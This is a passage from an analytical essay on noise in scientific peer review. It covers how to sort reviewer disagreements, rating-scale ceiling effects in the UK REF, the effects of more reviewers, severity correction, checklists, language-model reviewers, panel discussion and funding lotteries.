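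Their finding about area chairs is more worrying for Bailar's view of reviewing, because choosing a statistician to review a drug trial is of little use if the editor ignores any objection that the cardiologist didn't also make. Area chairs' decision notes mentioned 6% of the issues that one reviewer raised, compared with 57% of those that three or more raised. Correct issues were no more likely to be mentioned than incorrect ones. The final versions could also have distorted this comparison, and the notes contained only about four points on average, so area chairs may have considered more than they wrote down.

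### Sorting disagreements

An auditor can find out how much of a measured disagreement is a fault by sampling papers whose scores were far apart and going through the reasons in a fixed order.

Mistakes of fact come first because they are the easiest to settle. The auditor looks for a passage in the paper that proves one reviewer wrong. For example, a NeurIPS reviewer was surprised that a paper did not mention work by de Haan and colleagues on imitation learning, yet the published paper discusses it. The auditor has to check the version that the reviewer read, since the authors may have added the discussion later. If that version already included it, the reviewer made an error by any standard.

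When nobody has the facts wrong, the reviewers may only be using the scale differently. The auditor can test this by asking each reviewer to say in words what should happen to the submission. Kiesler gives the example of the US National Institute of Mental Health, which used a five-point scale where 1 was the best score and 2 was labelled "very good". Proposals needed an average of about 1.25 to get funding, so experienced reviewers knew that a 2 was a vote against. A new reviewer who believed the label might give a 2 to a proposal that ought to be funded. This kind of disagreement is also a fault, but more of the form than of the reviewers.

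If the recommendations really differ, the auditor shows each reviewer the other's comments, without the name or score, and asks whether any comment would change their recommendation and why. The auditor asks why because a reviewer may simply give in to a colleague who sounds confident. Bailar's cardiologist might accept the statistician's objection to the drug trial and say that she would not have spotted it herself. In that case, the recommendations differed because the reviewers had different expertise, and neither did anything wrong. The difference is a fault in the process only if some drug trials get a statistician and others, by chance, do not.

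Some reviewers will accept all of each other's points and still disagree because their values differ. Roediger describes a sound paper that supports Theory X. A supporter of Theory X recommends publication, while a supporter of Theory Y wants further research first. They may agree on all the facts and differ only in how much weight to give them. Neither reviewer is at fault, but the journal could settle the matter by deciding how much evidence it wants before it publishes such a claim.

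These categories can be hard to tell apart. A reviewer who calls a paper unoriginal may not know the literature or may have a stricter idea of originality, and the written review often doesn't show which. So two people should sort the same disagreements separately and report how often they chose the same category.

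## What noise costs and how to reduce it

One unlucky review can keep a paper from being published, and noise can also affect the assessment of a university department that has dozens of papers reviewed at once. Robert Ward, the first author of the H1 Connect study, simulated such an assessment in *Distortions from Unbiased Noise in Sequential Review* (2026). The errors did not cancel out across the papers, even though the simulated reviewers were as likely to be too generous as too harsh.

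### How the best departments lose stars

Ward simulated the Research Excellence Framework (REF), the UK's national assessment of university research. Each university reviews its own work and chooses what to submit. Expert panels then rate the papers on a scale from unclassified to 4*, or "world-leading", as the blog telescoper explains. According to Times Higher Education's *Fears over ‘polishing’ of REF statements spark audit calls* (2026), the next round will determine how the UK distributes around £2 billion a year.

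Unbiased errors can turn into bias. Suppose, for example, that an assessor gives a paper the correct rating 60% of the time, one star too many 20% of the time and one star too few 20% of the time.

| Correct rating | Gets 2* | Gets 3* | Gets 4* | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3* | 20% | 60% | 20% | 3.0 |
| 4* | 0% | 20% | 80% | 3.8 |

Errors in the two directions balance out for a 3* paper. A 4* paper can't be rated any higher, so an assessor who thinks too highly of it still gives it 4*, while one who thinks too little of it gives it 3*. A department whose papers all deserve 4* therefore averages 3.8, and submitting more papers only brings its average closer to that figure. Papers at the bottom of the scale are overrated on average for the same reason, but universities submit few of them.

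Suppose two departments submit 50 papers each. One has 45 papers that deserve 4* and five that deserve 3*, and the other has 40 and ten. Their correct averages are 3.9 and 3.8, but the panel's ratings will average about 3.72 and 3.64. Because the gap is smaller and the ratings still vary by chance, the weaker department will tie with or outscore the stronger one about one time in five. Departments closer in quality will swap places more often.

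Errors in the university's own review can also hurt strong departments. If a department has more than enough 4* papers, each 3* paper it mistakenly submits in place of a 4* paper makes the submission worse. Ward found that noise at both stages, combined with the limited scale, led to underestimates of the best departments. Most of the distortion in the rankings came from noise in the panels, and even a moderate amount of it distorted them severely.

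How much this matters in practice depends on how noisy the panels are, which is why Ward calls for an audit of their ratings. There is some evidence about the internal reviews. A researcher who worked with Steve Higgins describes on the higher education site Wonkhe how 23 senior academics in one department rated papers by 42 colleagues. The raters differed considerably in severity and agreed less at the top of the scale than at the bottom.

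When a conference has a fixed number of places, noise causes weaker papers to displace better ones. In the simulation of ICLR 2027 by Arbuzov and colleagues, 41% of the accepted papers were not in the top 32% by quality. The simulated conference rejected one in four papers from the top tenth, compared with one in eight in a simulation of ICLR 2023. Quality here means whatever the judgments of a paper's reviewers have in common, so these figures leave out errors that all the reviewers share.

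### More reviewers and finer scales

Adding reviewers is the only remedy here that reduces level, pattern and occasion noise together. The table applies the Spearman–Brown formula to the average single-reviewer reliability of 0.34. It uses Arbuzov and colleagues' figure of three hours per review.

| Reviewers | Reliability of the average | Noise, compared with one reviewer | Hours per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
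| 1 | 0.34 | 100% | 3 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 58% | 9 |
| 8 | 0.80 | 35% | 24 |
| 18 | 0.90 | 24% | 54 |

Agreement between reviewers is lower at large conferences. For ICLR 2027, Arbuzov and colleagues estimate a correlation of 0.19 between two reviewers' first opinions of a paper. With that correlation, three reviewers give a reliability of 0.41, and reaching 0.90 would take nearly 40 reviewers.

ICLR 2027 had 3.1 reviews per paper when the data were collected, down from 3.9 the year before. Returning to 3.9 would take about 33,000 more reviews, or fifty years of full-time work for one person. In the simulation, the extra reviews would raise the share of accepted papers that belong in the top 32% from 58.5% to 60.8%.

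A finer rating scale would have achieved almost as much without any extra reviews. Arbuzov and colleagues estimate that ICLR's move from six rating levels to four in 2027 lowered the same share by 1.6 to 2.2 points. With three reviews on four levels, 21% of the simulated papers had an average rating exactly at the acceptance cutoff, and the simulation chose among them at random.

They also propose that twenty people judge each paper briefly and that only the leading papers get full reviews. They have only modelled this so far, and estimate that it would take about 87 working years of reviewers' time for the 2027 submissions, compared with 188 for the first round of ordinary reviews.

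Funders can also add a second panel. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a randomised trial at Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, in which using two independent panels to score fellowship applications made decisions more reliable. Reviewers also put less emphasis on applicants' track records, which was unintended.

### Correcting for severity

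If a conference knows which reviewers are harsh, it can adjust their scores. *Calibration with confidence* presents a method that splits each score into the same three parts as the NeurIPS 2014 model. The method finds the item values and assessor severities that best fit all the scores, giving more weight to scores the assessors were confident about.

*Two cultures* (2020) reports that the ranking changed greatly when researchers applied this method to an internal funding competition at Coventry University, where 11 assessors had scored 44 bids and the university had funded 13. One unsuccessful bid, for example, had gone to two of the harshest assessors. But the new ranking is not necessarily better, and nobody knows the bids' true values.

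The method's developers also tested it on simulated data, where the true values are known. In that test, 15 assessors shared 3,000 items, so each assessed at least 200 on average, while a conference reviewer may have only four.

Subtracting each reviewer's average from their scores can do harm when reviewers have only a few papers. With the variances from NeurIPS 2014 and four papers per reviewer, it would lower the share of the variation that reflects the quality of the paper from 46% to 38%, because it penalises papers whose reviewer also had other good ones. Each reviewer would need about twelve papers before the correction helped. Statistical models like the one NeurIPS used avoid this by making only small adjustments for reviewers with few papers.

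Even a perfect correction removes only level noise, which made up little of the disagreement at NeurIPS in 2014 or in the Norwegian grant data of Hesselberg and colleagues.

Asking reviewers to rank proposals instead of rating them also removes differences in severity. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* compared the two for 3,156 applications to the Canadian Institutes of Health Research and found that ranking was more reliable. Both methods put early-career researchers at a disadvantage. As *A new approach to grant review assessments* points out, reviewers who rank proposals may still interpret the criteria differently, so pattern noise remains. Ranking also requires each reviewer to read several comparable proposals.

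### Criteria, training and feedback

*Noise* recommends breaking a judgement into parts and scoring each one before giving an overall score. This might reduce pattern noise by making reviewers consider the same things. But in the Australian grant data that Lee cites, ratings of originality and methodology were about as unreliable as overall ratings.

More detailed answers don't necessarily help either. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a study of a rating form at the Hogg Foundation, an American funder of mental health research, in which yes-or-no answers were as reliable as answers on a three-level scale. This is consistent with the ICLR result, because several yes-or-no answers still add up to a graded total, whereas ICLR made the overall rating itself coarser.

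Some funders make reviewers watch a short training video or attend a webinar. *Grant Peer Review* found no studies that had tested whether such programmes make scores more consistent.

Boudreau found 52 published field experiments on peer review of all kinds. Many of the changes they tested affected people's effort or participation more than their judgements. A trial at ICLR 2025 fits this pattern. A language model gave reviewers feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews, and 27% of the reviewers who got feedback revised their reviews. But according to *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025), reviewers who got feedback did not change their scores more than the control group did.

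A journal can test a new form by assigning it to a random half of its manuscripts, using at least two reviewers for every manuscript, and comparing the noise in the two halves in points. Longer or better-organised reviews would not show that the form had reduced noise.

### Discussion

Reviewers nearly always agree more after discussion. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) reports how often reviewers agreed on panels that allocated time at the ALMA radio observatory in Chile. Before the panel met, if one reviewer put a proposal in the top tenth, there was a 19% chance that another reviewer did too, compared with 10% if they had been guessing. After discussion, the chance was 34%.

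Reviewers on a panel can reach full agreement without making the panel's decisions any less noisy. Suppose three reviewers give a proposal 3, 6 and 9, then discuss it and all settle on 6. That is the average of their original scores, so another panel would be just as likely to reach a different result as if the scores had been averaged without discussion. If all three had instead settled on 9 to match the most confident reviewer, the result would depend on one person instead of three and would be about 1.7 times as noisy. Discussion makes different panels agree more only if it brings out things that another panel would also discover.

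In most studies that can test it, discussion among reviewers hardly makes the outcome more reliable. It did little or nothing to increase agreement between the recreated NIH panels or between the two NeurIPS committees of 2021. Pina and colleagues cite earlier grant studies in which discussion reduced disagreement among raters but did not make the final score more reliable. Bast's small experiment at ESA is an exception.

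Discussion also moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line, according to estimates cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion*. This is a small effect for a meeting that takes up the whole panel's time, and some of the changes will be for the worse.

Huang describes a large randomised trial by Stelmakh and colleagues that found no evidence that the person who opened the discussion had an unusual influence on the outcome. Among ICLR papers that authors did not withdraw, about three in ten had one rating at least two points below all the others. In half of these cases the reviewer raised the low rating, and the conference accepted 53% of those papers, compared with 19% of the papers whose low rating stayed.

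Those reviewers may have had good reason to change their minds. But Arbuzov and colleagues simulated score changes by reviewers who had learned nothing new. Only about a third of the papers these changes brought in belonged in the top 32%, compared with half of the papers they displaced.

### Checklists

A shared checklist makes reviewers consider the same points, so it can reduce pattern noise and also catch lapses of attention. But if the list leaves out something important, all the reviewers may overlook it. The list therefore helps only if

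squared noise removed > squared bias added

*Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* tests this with checklists made from old reviews. A language model collected criticisms that someone could check against the paper and grouped similar ones into questions, such as whether the paper compares its method with suitable alternatives. If the questions are too specific, reviewers of the same paper rarely raise the same one, and if they are too broad, they apply to every paper. Liu and colleagues chose a 100-question version because it gave the largest difference between how much reviews of the same paper overlapped and how much reviews of different papers did.

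They then used language models to simulate reviewers of 30 papers each from NeurIPS and ICLR. Without the checklist, each simulated reviewer looked at only one group of issues, and they treated the average score from nearly 50 such reviewers as the correct score. For a committee of three, the checklist reduced the mean squared error by 58% for the NeurIPS papers and 21% for the ICLR papers.

We can use the errors reported for one reviewer and for four reviewers to work out roughly how much noise the checklist removed and how much bias it added.

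| Reviewers | Squared noise removed | Squared bias added, NeurIPS | Squared bias added, ICLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.17 |

Averaging already removes much of the noise in a large committee, which leaves less for the checklist to remove, but it does not reduce the bias the checklist adds. The ICLR checklist does more harm than good with about five or more reviewers, and the NeurIPS checklist with about ten or more. Most journals and conferences use fewer than five reviewers, so they could benefit from a checklist.

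The simulation by Liu and colleagues probably exaggerates how much a checklist reduces noise. It limited each reviewer without a checklist to a different group of issues but gave every reviewer with a checklist the same full list, so much of the reduction comes from the setup.

They also ran a small study with people. Twenty participants each ranked two sets of three NeurIPS papers, one set with a checklist that a language model had filled in and the other without. Participants ordered about 29 of 60 pairs differently from the conference without the checklist (an error of 0.48) and about 13 of 60 with it (0.22). Unlike in the simulation, the checklist reduced bias as well as noise.

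This is encouraging, but without the checklist the participants did hardly better than guessing, so they were probably not judging the papers as carefully as real reviewers would. The study also used only six papers, chosen to differ clearly in quality, while conferences most need help with papers of nearly equal quality.

### Reviews by language models

The same condition applies to language models that write reviews. A model can review a paper repeatedly at little cost, and its reviews are often very consistent. *APRES* (2026) compared the rate of disagreement between pairs of models with that between the NeurIPS committees. Many pairs disagreed less often than the committees, especially when both models came from the same family, but some pairs from different families disagreed more often than random decisions would have.

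Consistent verdicts can still share a large error. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty models review ICLR 2027 submissions using the conference's four-point scale. When four of the models reviewed 24 papers a second time, between one and five papers per model switched between rejection and acceptance. Yet Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 favoured acceptance for 82% of the papers, and Opus 5.5, released seven months later, for 12%, compared with 31% for human reviewers.

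We can use these results to check whether the models meet the condition. On average, Opus 4.6 rated the papers about 0.6 points higher than the human reviewers, which is a squared bias of nearly 0.4. Judging by the spread of that year's human ratings, the average of three reviewers has a squared noise of about 0.13. Replacing three people with Opus 4.6 would therefore add more error than it removed, even if the model were perfectly consistent. Opus 5.5 adds almost no bias of this kind, because its average rating was within 0.1 points of the human average. A conference would have to repeat the check whenever the model changed.

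A conference that accepts a fixed number of papers could avoid this problem by using a model only to rank them. In a second sample, Guo asked the models where each paper stood among all submissions. The answers from Opus 5.5 correlated at 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third human reviewer. Two OpenAI models also did better than the third reviewer. The samples had only about a hundred papers each, so these differences could be due to chance.

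Models also share errors about particular papers, which ranking doesn't remove. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, found that AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. Two human reviewers' first ratings at ICLR 2025 also correlated at 0.15, so that figure alone doesn't show that the models were poor reviewers. But because the models share errors, averaging more AI reviews adds little. If these correlations are for single reviews, the average of ten AI reviews would correlate at about 0.20 with a separate human rating, compared with about 0.31 for the average of ten human reviews.

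Many human reviewers already use language models, which may be making their reviews less independent. Gusev (2026), in *Twice-Told Critiques*, measured how much the criticisms in two reviews of the same paper overlap. At ICLR the overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027, and the number of new problems that a third review added fell from 6.12 to 5.46. Reviews that a detector flagged as AI-written or AI-edited overlapped more than others, but the overlap also rose between unflagged reviews. More overlap may make reviewers agree more, but it gives the area chair less information.

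*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at ICML 2026 that compared a ban on language models with a policy that let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text. The choice of policy had almost no effect on acceptance rates (27.0% under the ban and 26.5% under the other policy) or average scores. We can't tell from these averages whether noise or shared errors changed. Some reviewers also broke the ban (22.5% of those surveyed admitted using a language model), so the two groups differed less than intended.

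### Lotteries at the funding line

When reviewers can't reliably rank the proposals near the funding line, a funder can draw lots among them. The Swiss National Science Foundation uses a statistical model to estimate each proposal's rank and how uncertain that rank is. It funds proposals clearly above the line, rejects those clearly below it, and can draw lots among those whose range of plausible ranks includes the line.

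A lottery among borderline proposals does not reduce noise and can slightly increase it. Suppose there is money for half of these proposals, and two panels' scores for them would have a correlation of 0.2. The two panels would make different decisions on about 44% of the proposals, while two lottery draws would differ on about 50%. But the lottery saves the panel the time it would have spent on nearly equal proposals, and applicants know that chance decided.

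In a simulation reported in *Reliability, bias and randomisation in peer review*, Hulkes, Brophy and Steyn (2025) found that partial lotteries of the kind funders typically use also had little effect on bias. A draw treats everyone in it equally, but the reviewers' scores decide who gets into it, so prejudiced reviewers can still keep an applicant out by scoring them below the borderline group.

Tang and colleagues propose a different kind of lottery, meant to reduce noise. Before review, a conference would randomly reject some of the papers whose authors had volunteered for the draw. Reviewers would then have fewer papers and more time for each. In the model, researchers with weaker papers volunteer because they have less to lose and also care about the quality of what they read.

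The benefit depends on how strongly noise responds to reviewers' workload. In their main examples, noise is proportional to the eighth power of the share of papers that reach review. If all authors took part and the conference rejected 10% of papers at random, noise would fall to 0.9⁸, or 43%, of its original level. Reviewers with a tenth less work seem very unlikely to become more than twice as consistent. NeurIPS grew more than fivefold between its two experiments without becoming measurably noisier, although it also recruited many more reviewers.
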